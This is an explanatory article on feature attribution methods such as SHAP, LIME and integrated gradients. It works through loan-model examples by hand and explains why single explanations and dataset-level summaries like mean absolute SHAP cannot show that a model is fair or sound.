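# Feature attributions over a dataset: what they show about a model, and why they cannot show that it is fair or sound

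## What does a feature attribution say about one prediction?

A feature attribution is a number that measures how far one input of a predictive model moved one of its predictions away from a reference value, usually the model's average prediction. Banks, hospitals and scientists rely on models that are too complicated to read, such as several hundred combined decision trees or a neural network with millions of weights. The score such a model returns doesn't show which inputs mattered, so attribution methods break it down by input. For a loan applicant, the attributions might be +20 points for a high income and −5 for existing debts. Developers use attributions to look for faults in a model, lenders use them to explain refusals, and researchers average them over many cases to describe a model as a whole.

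The model is a function f that takes a list of d features, x = (x1, …, xd), and returns one number, f(x). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines the attribution problem as distributing that number among the features. Any such division needs a starting point, because "income added 0.2" is incomplete without the value to which the 0.2 was added.

### The Shapley formula

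Scientists use one attribution method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), far more than any other, according to Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. It goes back to Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who built on a result in game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's joint winnings among its players when some players are worth more in company than alone. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. The attribution of feature i is

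φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i.

S is a coalition, a set of features that count as known while the others count as unknown. The value function v gives the expected score for this case based on the known features alone. It equals the average prediction over the background data, a set of cases that represent people in general, when no features are known, and f(x) when all of them are. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i joins the coalition S.

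The first bracket is a weight, in which |S| is the number of features in S. If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the features in S are revealed before i. So φ(i) is the average change in the expected score when feature i is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The averaging matters because features often affect the score jointly, in which case the change tends to be credited to whichever feature is revealed last, and no order is better justified than the others.

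Along any one order, the jumps lead from the average prediction to the actual one, so they add up to the difference between the two. Their averages must do the same:

φ(1) + … + φ(d) = f(x) − average prediction

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only the Shapley formula satisfies it along with two other requirements. The first is that a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. The second, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall. The proof assumes that a value function has already been chosen, and most of the later disputes are about that choice.

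Computing the formula exactly is slow because d features form 2^d coalitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), notes that exact computation is generally infeasible above about 20 features. Practitioners therefore sample coalitions or, for decision trees, use a faster exact algorithm.

### A loan model worked by hand

Take a model with three features: income a, debt b and loan length c. Each is either +1 (high, or long) or −1 (low, or short), independently of the others and equally often. The score, which the bank reads as a chance of repayment, is

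f = 0.5 + 0.2a + 0.2bc

A high income raises the score by 0.2, and a low income lowers it by the same amount. Debt and loan length affect the score only in combination. The score rises when they match, as when a large debt goes with a long loan, and falls when they don't. The average score over all applicants is 0.5 because a and bc both average zero.

An applicant with a high income and a high debt who wants a long loan, (1, 1, 1), scores 0.9. That leaves 0.4 to divide. Income is easy, since the expected score goes up by 0.2 whenever income becomes known. With debt the timing matters. While the loan length is unknown, a high debt changes nothing, because a long loan and a short one are equally likely and their effects cancel. Once the loan length is known, the debt completes the match and brings 0.2. The six possible orders give these jumps:

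| Order of discovery | Income a | Debt b | Loan length c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| a, c, b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b, c, a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| c, a, b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The attributions are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to the required 0.4. The formula gives the same value for debt in fewer steps. Its second bracket is 0.2 for the coalitions {c} and {a, c}, whose weights are 1/6 and 1/3, and zero for the other two coalitions, so debt's attribution is 0.2 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 0.1.

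These attributions depend on the background data. Suppose the bank keeps the same model and applicant but compares the applicant only with other high earners. The average prediction rises to 0.7, the amount to divide shrinks to 0.2, and income gets an attribution of zero because a high income no longer distinguishes this applicant from the others.

### Two ways to fill in what is unknown

The loan example avoids a difficulty by making its features independent. Real features rarely are, and then it matters how one fills in the unknown ones. Interventional SHAP keeps the known features at the applicant's values and draws the unknown ones from the background data without regard to the known ones:

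v(S) = E[ f(known values of x, random values for the rest) ]

Conditional SHAP draws the unknown features only from cases that agree with the applicant on the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X), given that X agrees with x on S ]

Researchers also call them marginal and observational Shapley values. When all features are independent, the two are equal, as they are for the loan model.

Interventional SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. Suppose a model uses age and years in work, and the applicant is 20 years old. To value the coalition that contains only age, the computation keeps the age at 20, takes years in work from random background cases, and averages f over the resulting inputs. Some of these inputs will be 20-year-olds with 35 years in work. No training case constrained the model's outputs for them, but the average includes those outputs with the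 same weight as the others.

Conditional SHAP stays among plausible cases, but it requires the distribution of the unknown features given every possible set of known ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the difficulty of estimating this as the method's disadvantage compared with interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP can also credit a feature that the model ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features. The model is f = x1, so it ignores x2, but in the data the two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. For the case (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average is 1/2. Learning that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is also 1, which raises the expected score from 1/2 to 1. Conditional SHAP therefore gives each feature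 1/4, while interventional SHAP gives 1/2 to x1 and nothing to x2.

This happens with real data too. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitted model ignored seven of the ten features. Conditional SHAP still gave those seven features nonzero attributions. They also noticed that if a patient shares no exact feature value with anyone else in the data, conditional SHAP computed directly from the data gives all features the same attribution, however the model uses them. Smoothing the data helps, but different amounts of smoothing give different attributions.

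Researchers disagree about whether the conditional or the interventional version is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, then assumed independent features to make them computable, which in effect yields the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation is the correct definition, because learning what an input does to an output requires changing that input and leaving the others alone. Other researchers, working on risk management, object that this evaluates a model on inputs that never occur in the data.

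Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the application. They trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the top-ranked features to their average values one by one, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking, because the conditional one gave some credit to features that the model barely used. In a second test, they simulated patients' response to a drug as the effect of 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional version recovered more of the 40, because it spreads credit over correlated genes when the model uses only one of them.

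*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more critical, and cautions against both versions outside the narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. For inspecting one particular model, Janzing and colleagues' argument seems stronger, because a feature the model doesn't use should get zero. However, getting that zero requires running the model on cases like the 20-year-old with 35 years in work. Someone who sees a SHAP value without being told which version it is cannot tell whether the model uses the feature at all.

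### Three other methods

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of one case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions, and they describe the model only near that case.

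*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients, a method that suits neural networks and other models whose score has a slope with respect to each feature. The user chooses a baseline input, such as an all-black image, and follows a straight line from it to the actual input. A feature's attribution is the average slope of the score with respect to that feature along the line, multiplied by how much the feature's value changes from the baseline to the input. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the score of the baseline.

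Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method works backwards through a network from the score to the inputs. At each layer it distributes the score over the neurons below, typically in proportion to what each contributed, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues stress that many ways of dividing the score satisfy this conservation rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares several that divide a language model's raw score for a predicted word among the words of its input.

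These methods can disagree even when they are computed correctly. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0, 0) gives the loan applicant the same 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as SHAP. With the baseline (−1, −1, −1), which also scores 0.5, it gives 0.4 to income and nothing to debt or loan length, because the slopes for those two cancel out, being negative on the first half of the line and positive on the second. The choice of method matters as much as the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. For the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while a Shapley division splits it equally. They concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

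Sarpong and Commey cite a test of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want authors to report those assumptions with the numbers.

### What an attribution is not

An attribution describes what moved the model's output, not what causes the outcome in the world. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu, where a sneeze and a headache count towards the prediction. The sneeze moved the model's output towards flu, but in the patient, flu causes the sneeze. Janzing and colleagues explicitly treat the inputs as causes of the model's output, and make no claim about how the features affect one another outside the model.

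A feature attribution is also not a recommendation. Consider a second applicant to the same bank, with a low income, a high debt and a request for a short loan. The score is 0.1, and the attributions are −0.2 for income, −0.1 for debt and −0.1 for loan length. The applicant cannot raise their income at will, so they try to fix the other two by paying off the debt and asking for a longer loan. The score stays at 0.1 because debt and loan length still do not match. Changing either one alone would have raised it to 0.5.

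The good result in the LendingClub test does not contradict this, because Chen and colleagues used a logistic regression. Its log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so a feature's interventional attribution is exactly the change that follows from setting it to its average. This is not guaranteed for more flexible models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference from the baseline and combine linearly when models do. With these methods, using the attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the score can be no better than guessing at random. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no single method can in general both point people to changes that would alter their decision and stay stable when the input changes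 slightly. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested explanations for refused loans and reports a case in which 22.2 per cent of the refused applicants could make no change that would alter their prediction, so any list of important features would have misled them.

A feature attribution also does not show whether the prediction is good. The Shapley formula uses the model and the background data, but not the later outcome, so if the applicant with the score of 0.9 defaults, the attributions remain 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Someone who knows the subject has to judge the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94 per cent of the test messages. For one message, LIME gave weight to the word "Posting", which belongs to the message header and has no connection with either topic. In the training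 data, 99 per cent of the messages with that word were about atheism.

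## Why can one explained prediction not describe a model?

One explained prediction describes a whole model only if each feature has the same effect everywhere. This is true of additive linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. The interventional SHAP value of feature i is then

φ(i) = w(i) × [x(i) − average of feature i]

Suppose an applicant earns 60,000 a year, applicants earn 40,000 on average, and income has an attribution of +10 points. The extra 20,000 added 10 points, so income is worth half a point per thousand. The same rate applies to everyone else, so an applicant who earns 30,000 will get −5 points for income.

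This rule fails when features interact. In the three-feature loan model, where debt and loan length count only in combination, debt has an attribution of +0.1 for the applicant (1, 1, 1). The applicant (1, 1, −1) has the same income and high debt but wants a short loan. This applicant's score is lower, at 0.5, and debt has an attribution of −0.1. Anyone who concluded from the first explanation that the bank rewards debt would be wrong about half of the applicants with high debts.

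The first explanation contains no warning of this, because an additive model could have produced it too. Take 0.5 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.1c, which gives (1, 1, 1) the same score of 0.9 and the same attributions of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The two models differ only for other applicants:

| Applicant (income, debt, loan length) | Loan model: score | Loan model: debt's attribution | Additive model: score | Additive model: debt's attribution |
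|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compare two classifiers of iris flowers. The linear one relies on sepal width for every flower, while the non-linear one uses a mix of width and length that varies from flower to flower. In the same paper, a neural network that recognises ships relied most on the wheelhouse in some pictures and on the sails or the bow in others, so explaining a single prediction would have shown only part of what the network relies on.

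### What one case can prove

A single case is still enough for some claims. If gender has a nonzero interventional SHAP value for one applicant, then the model's output depends on gender for at least some inputs. The formula averages changes in the expected score, and those changes would all be zero if the model ignored gender. So one case can refute the claim that a model never uses a feature. (Conditional SHAP doesn't allow this inference, since it can credit features that the model ignores.)

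An attribution of zero proves much less. Income had an attribution of zero when the bank compared its applicant only with other high earners, although the model still used income in the same way. Even when a zero does reflect how the model treated one applicant, the model may treat other applicants differently. Claims that a model usually or never relies on a feature are about a population, so they need evidence from that population.

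Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, make this point about gender in a loan model, leaving aside features such as job title that correlate with gender. They write that if gender strongly affects the decision on one applicant, we may suspect discrimination, and if it barely matters, we may feel reassured. They call both observations exploratory and want a population of cases before anyone claims that the model is fair or that it discriminates. This is slightly too strict for claims of discrimination, because a large attribution to gender in one case already proves that the model uses gender at least sometimes, though it doesn't show how often or in whose favour.

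Zhou and colleagues also measured how wrong people can be when they generalise from one case. They used a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative with 95.6 per cent accuracy. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48, on a scale where the largest value in the test data is 1. A reader might infer that words that are even more positive, such as "flawless", have values of at least 0.48. In the test data, 3.1 per cent of such words did. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the rule would have to allow any value from −0.01 to 1, which shows little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive verdict.

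They then simulated a reader who studies 1, 10 or 30 randomly chosen sentences and expects the SHAP values of strongly positive words to fall within the middle 90 per cent of the values seen so far. On 1,910 other sentences, this expectation was correct for 45 per cent of the words after one sentence, 75 per cent after 10 and 82 per cent after 30. Some of the improvement came from the expected range growing wider. It excluded 56 per cent of all SHAP values in the data after one sentence, but only 26 per cent after 30.

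A second simulated reader assumed that words of above-average positivity have above-average attributions, and used the sentences only to set the two thresholds. This reader was right 63, 71 and 66 per cent of the time. Extra cases helped this reader little because the assumption described the model poorly.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people who had studied a larger number of different cases with LIME or SHAP explanations were better at predicting the model's decisions. But studying many explanations takes time. Zhou and colleagues needed about three hours and 300 sentences to write nine rules that covered every word. The rules were right 89.4 per cent of the time on new sentences, compared with roughly 75 per cent for random guesses with equally wide ranges.

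### How many cases it takes to see a rare rule

Suppose a model follows some special rule in a share p of cases, for example by marking down everyone who worked for a certain employer. A random case misses the rule with probability 1 − p, and k independent random cases all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^k

If the rule affects 2 per cent of applicants, the chances of missing it are:

| Explained cases | Chance that none shows the rule |
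|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 30 | 55% |
| 149 | just under 5% |

It therefore takes 149 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rule at least once. For small p the number is close to 3/p, so a rule half as common takes about twice as many cases. If 300 random cases show no sign of a rule, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that it affects no more than about 1 per cent of the population, though this does not show that the rule doesn't exist.

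Seeing a rule once also doesn't show how common it is. If the rule affected 2 per cent of cases, a sample of 149 would contain about three of them. Finding three in 149 is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true share anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per cent.

The share p depends on where the cases come from. Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about one fifth of the horse pictures. An auditor who draws 14 horse pictures at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the tag at least once. But the dataset has 20 classes, and if horses made up a twentieth of the pictures, tagged horses would make up only about 1 per cent of the dataset. The auditor would then need to draw 299 pictures from the whole dataset for the same chance. An auditor who suspects a problem in one group should therefore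 draw cases from that group.

The formula applies only to random draws, not to hand-picked examples. It gives only the chance that the sample includes an affected case, and somebody still has to notice the pattern. More often than not, a random sample of 30 explanations would include no case affected by the rule that affects 2 per cent of cases, and Zhou and colleagues already consider 30 cumbersome to inspect by hand.

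### What attributions leave open about changed inputs

A positive attribution for income may not show that a higher income would raise the score further, even in the case that the attribution explains. People often infer that it would, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that this inference can be no better than a guess.

The result covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature models, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its one-feature model were the whole model.

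Suppose a model's score depends only on income, the average score is 0.5, and an applicant scores 0.6. Any method that satisfies completeness must give income an attribution of 0.1. In model A, the score rises steadily with income. Model B has the same average and gives this applicant the same score, but it has a small dip around the applicant's income, where earning slightly more lowers the score. The attribution is 0.1 in both models, so it cannot show whether a small raise would increase the applicant's score. By linearity, the same problem applies to models with many features, because any of the one-feature parts could contain such a dip.

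Any procedure that uses only the attributions to predict whether a small raise would increase the score must predict an increase equally often for A and B, because their attributions are the same. If it predicts an increase with probability q, it is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities always add up to 1, so averaged over A and B, the procedure is no more accurate than a coin toss.

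The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain pairs like A and B, which is easily true of neural networks. It also assumes that the question is about the model's behaviour near the case, while the attribution also depends, through the background data or baseline, on the model's behaviour farther away. If the bank guarantees that its model is linear, the theorem no longer applies, and the sign of the weight follows from the attribution, as in the income example above.

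This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for all the models in a rich class, but it does not imply that attributions point the wrong way for a typical model. Still, a person who has only the attributions cannot tell whether they point the wrong way for a particular model. The remedy proposed in the same paper is to decide exactly which change matters and run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For example, to find out how a raise of 1,000 affects this applicant's score, the bank can enter the new income and read the result.

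Another response is to change the attribution method. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) replaces the background data with small random changes around the case, and measures how much the spread of the scores shrinks when a feature is held fixed. The model's behaviour far from the case then has little influence on the attribution. However, the spread is the same whether the score rises or falls with the feature, and for a linear model the size of the attribution depends on the square of the weight. The method therefore cannot be used to answer the question about the raise either.

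### How many cases an outside auditor needs

The explanations so far have been honest, but a company that wants to look fair might supply false ones, and outsiders may be unable to run its model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases an auditor would need to detect this. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, such as job applicants, with the company's decision and explanation for each, and has no other access to the model.

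An explanation can be treated as a simple rule plus a region around the case in which the rule is supposed to match the model. For example, a company might tell a rejected applicant that it rejects nearly everybody with under two years' experience and no degree. An auditor can test this by counting how many other applicants in the region the company accepted. An explanation fails if the rule and the model disagree on more than a chosen fraction of the region, and the auditor's task is to estimate the share of explanations that fail.

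The difficulty is finding other applicants in the region. If it contains one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 will include only one on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality λ of a set of explanations as the share of the population in the smallest region. They prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ. With substantially fewer cases, for any auditing procedure there is some combination of model and explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a procedure that succeeds with roughly on the order of 1/λ cases, so an audit is feasible when the regions are large.

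The region that an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. In one of the paper's examples, the cases lie on three concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. Suppose the company explains a decision on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies within a ball around the case. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most a share 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion. Nobody has a sample large enough to test a rule that covers so few cases, and the paper concludes that an auditor in this position needs access to the model itself.

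The proofs cover models with two possible decisions, and the lower bound assumes that at least one feature varies continuously. They do not cover SHAP, because a SHAP value does not specify a region or a rule. This is hardly an advantage for SHAP, because an auditor cannot check an explanation against other cases if it implies nothing definite about them.

### Which problems more cases solve

The loan model has only eight possible kinds of applicant, so explaining one of each would reveal everything about it, including the interaction. Larger samples also solve the problem of rare rules, and the formula gives the sample size needed. Continuous features are harder because any sample leaves out possible cases that fall between the ones it includes.

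In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. Interventional SHAP is informative for decision trees with a known depth limit, but it is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth and remains so after any finite number of explained cases.

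The SHAP values of a case depend only on the model's average score and its scores at points that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can enclose each of the other cases in the sample in its own tiny box that avoids all those points, and give these cases any scores without changing the SHAP values. Even additive models have this problem if their one-feature parts can be arbitrarily complicated trees. In an additive model, the SHAP values of many cases trace out the curve that links a feature to its effect, but the curve could take any shape between two neighbouring cases.

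Günther and colleagues require certainty and do not address what many explanations might make probable. In practice, people fill the gaps by assuming that the model behaves similarly for similar cases. This assumption is often reasonable, but it has to come from knowledge of the model, such as a limit on the depth of its trees. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend supplying such information with the explanation.

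Explaining more cases also doesn't correct an error that occurs in every explanation. In Janzing and colleagues' example, two features are always equal and the model ignores one of them. Conditional SHAP gives the ignored feature a nonzero attribution in both of the cases that occur, so every additional explanation would repeat the error.

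## How are attributions combined over a dataset, and what does each summary hide?

Combining attributions starts with a table that has one row per case and one column per feature. Each row explains one prediction, so its entries add up to that prediction minus the average prediction. For the loan model, which has eight equally common kinds of applicant, the whole table fits on a page:

| Applicant (income, debt, loan length) | Score | Income | Debt | Loan length |
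|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

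Real tables can have thousands of rows and hundreds of columns, so people reduce each column to one number or one picture.

### Why plain averages cancel out

The plain average of every column is zero, although the model uses all three features. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, prove that with conditional SHAP this average is zero for every feature of every model. Their argument is based on the expected score given the known features, which averages over all cases to the overall average score, whichever features are known. In the loan model, for example, the expected score is 0.7 for high earners and 0.3 for low earners, which averages to 0.5. Learning one more feature therefore changes the expected score of individual cases but not the average over all cases. A feature's attribution is a weighted sum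 of these changes, so it also averages to zero.

Interventional SHAP has the same property when the features are independent, because the two versions then coincide, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes. It also has this property without independence if the explained cases serve as the background data. An interventional attribution averages comparisons of the explained case with each background case. If comparing applicant A with applicant B gives income +0.3, then comparing B with A gives it −0.3, because the Shapley formula makes the same replacements in reverse. Every pair of applicants is compared in both directions, so each feature's contributions cancel over the dataset.

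Plain averages therefore cannot rank features over a whole population, but they can still describe groups within it. For example, income's average attribution is +0.2 among high earners and −0.2 among low earners.

### The mean absolute value and the root mean square

The usual remedy is to drop the signs before averaging:

mean absolute attribution of feature i = ( |φ1(i)| + … + |φn(i)| ) / n

Here n is the number of cases and φk(i) is the attribution of feature i in case k. The result is the average amount by which the feature moves the score, regardless of direction. It is 0.2 for income and 0.1 each for debt and loan length. The *bar plot* page of the SHAP software's documentation gives this average as the standard measure of a feature's overall importance.

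*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) is a typical recent use. It trained three models to predict where drug-carrying fat particles go in the body, and computed each feature's mean absolute SHAP value on test cases not used in training. It then merged the three feature rankings into one.

Kelen and colleagues object that the mean absolute value has no theoretical foundation, which makes its behaviour hard to reason about. For example, the averages no longer sum to a meaningful quantity. In the loan model they sum to 0.4, but the score differs from 0.5 by only 0.2 on average.

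The root mean square is an alternative that squares the attributions instead of dropping their signs:

root mean square of feature i = √[ ( φ1(i)² + … + φn(i)² ) / n ]

Because the plain average is zero, this is also the standard deviation of the attributions. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021), which uses hospital data, proposes ranking features by its square, the variance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends the variance as a test of whether a feature matters anywhere, since an attribution can be zero in one case and large in others. *CIMLA* (Dibaeinia and Sinha, 2023) compares two models of gene activity, one for each condition, such as disease and health. It subtracts one model's SHAP values from the other's and takes the root mean square of the differences.

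For the loan model, the root mean square is again 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, because the attributions in each column all have the same size. When sizes vary, it differs from the mean absolute value because squaring makes large attributions count for more. In a linear model, where the attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, the root mean square equals the size of the weight times the feature's standard deviation. If all features are standardised to a standard deviation of 1, it equals the size of the weight. The mean absolute value also depends on how the feature's values are distributed. With a weight of 1, it is 1 for a standardised yes-or-no feature that is true of half the cases, but only 0.28 for one that is true of 2 per cent.

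Neither measure shows the direction of an effect. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score language models' answers, therefore reports both the mean absolute SHAP value and the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values. In the loan model, this correlation is 1 for income. It is 0 for debt, because high debt raises the score as often as it lowers it. The study also measures relative importance by ranking the features within each case and taking the harmonic mean of each feature's ranks, which favours features that sometimes come first. A feature that ranks first in half the cases and tenth in the others gets 1.8, compared with 5.5 for an ordinary average.

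A correlation of 0 means that no single direction describes the feature's effect, but the feature may still be important. *φ-Table* (2025) deals with this by using the mean absolute value to select features for its table, then fitting a simpler model to the original model's predictions to estimate the directions and their uncertainty.

### A rare flag with a large effect

A mean also combines the size of a feature's effect with how often the effect occurs. Suppose a bank's model subtracts 0.40 from the score of any applicant with a certain flag on file, such as a past court judgment, and 2 per cent of applicants have the flag. Another feature splits applicants into two halves and makes a difference of 0.04 between their scores. Both effects are added to the rest of the score.

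The average applicant has already lost 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 to the flag. An applicant with the flag therefore gets an attribution of −0.392, and everyone else gets +0.008. The mean absolute value is

0.02 × 0.392 + 0.98 × 0.008 = 0.0157

The common feature has an attribution of +0.02 or −0.02 in every case, so its mean absolute attribution is 0.020 and it ranks above the flag, even though the flag can turn a comfortable approval into a refusal. A developer who dropped features from the bottom of this ranking would drop the flag first.

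In general, a flag that a share p of cases have and that changes the score by an amount D has a mean absolute attribution of 2p(1 − p)D. A flag that half of all applicants have and that changes the score by 0.031 also has a mean of 0.0157, so the mean alone cannot distinguish a mild effect on many people from a severe effect on a few.

The root mean square reverses the order, giving the flag 0.056 and the common feature 0.020. The mean ranks the flag lower when fewer than about 2.6 per cent of applicants have it, but the root mean square does so only below about 0.25 per cent. According to *beeswarm plot*, another page of SHAP's documentation, the default order favours broad average effects over rare large ones. The page suggests sorting by the largest absolute attribution to find features that matter greatly for individuals. The flag then scores 0.392, and it would score close to 0.40 if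 it were much rarer. But a feature with a single extreme value caused by a typing error could rank just as highly.

### Four summaries of the same attributions

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, examined how much the choice of summary matters for two real datasets. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and their model for it predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. NHANES comes from a long-running health study, and their model for it predicts a person's risk of death from age, blood tests, blood pressure and other measurements. They computed SHAP values for all the training cases and ranked the features by four statistics:

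- The mean absolute value.
- The range, which is the highest attribution minus the lowest.
- The typical range, which is the 95th percentile of the attributions minus the 5th.
- The frequency in the top three, which is the share of cases where the feature has one of the three largest absolute attributions.

Age came first by mean absolute value in both models, but the rankings diverged further down. In the Adult model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Okeson and colleagues suggest that a developer who sees such a jump should check whether the extreme values are real or errors.

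Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34 per cent. Someone who saw only the ranking by mean absolute value might wrongly conclude that capital gain is one of the main influences on almost everyone's prediction.

This mistake is an example of the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about individuals from a figure that describes a group. Okeson and colleagues warn that relying on one summary statistic can lead to it, and that an average can hide a model's harmful behaviour towards a particular group, such as older patients or patients with certain existing conditions.

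In the NHANES model, the attributions for both red and white blood cell counts had a large range, but only those for the white cell count also had a large typical range. This suggests that the white cell count matters for a sizeable group of people, while the red cell count's large range may come from outliers.

However, the statistics that resist outliers can also remove a small group of real people. For the rare flag, the 5th and 95th percentiles are both +0.008, since 98 per cent of applicants have that attribution. The results are:

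| Statistic | Rare flag | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.0157 | 0.020 |
| Range | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Typical range | 0 | 0.04 |

The typical range makes it appear that the model does not use the flag. The frequency in the top three is only slightly more informative. If at least three other features usually move the score by more than 0.008, the flag is in the top three only 2 per cent of the time. Okeson and colleagues concede that the percentiles and the number three are somewhat arbitrary.

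Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers in the summer of 2020 to study how people use these rankings. Nine had used SHAP. All ten relied on the ranking by mean absolute value somewhere in their work, for instance to check that the top features were reasonable, to decide which features to study closely or to explain a model to colleagues. Some already knew that the ranking gives little weight to rare features with large effects.

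Seven of the ten came back for a second interview of about an hour. Each looked at one of the two models, first with the usual ranking and then with all four rankings. Both times, the researchers asked participants what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a layperson, and what they would do next to debug it. Participants tended to concentrate on three to five features when they saw only the usual ranking. They became less certain when they saw all four, and one said they no longer knew which ranking to trust.

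Five of the seven participants looked for features on which the rankings disagreed, which led one of them to trace capital gain's high mean to outliers. Another participant started from the ranking by how often features were in the top three, looked more closely at diastolic blood pressure and noticed patients with values below 20, which are hardly realistic and probably missing or mistyped. Three participants looked for features that ranked highly on several lists and trusted those more. The most common complaint was that comparing several rankings takes time.

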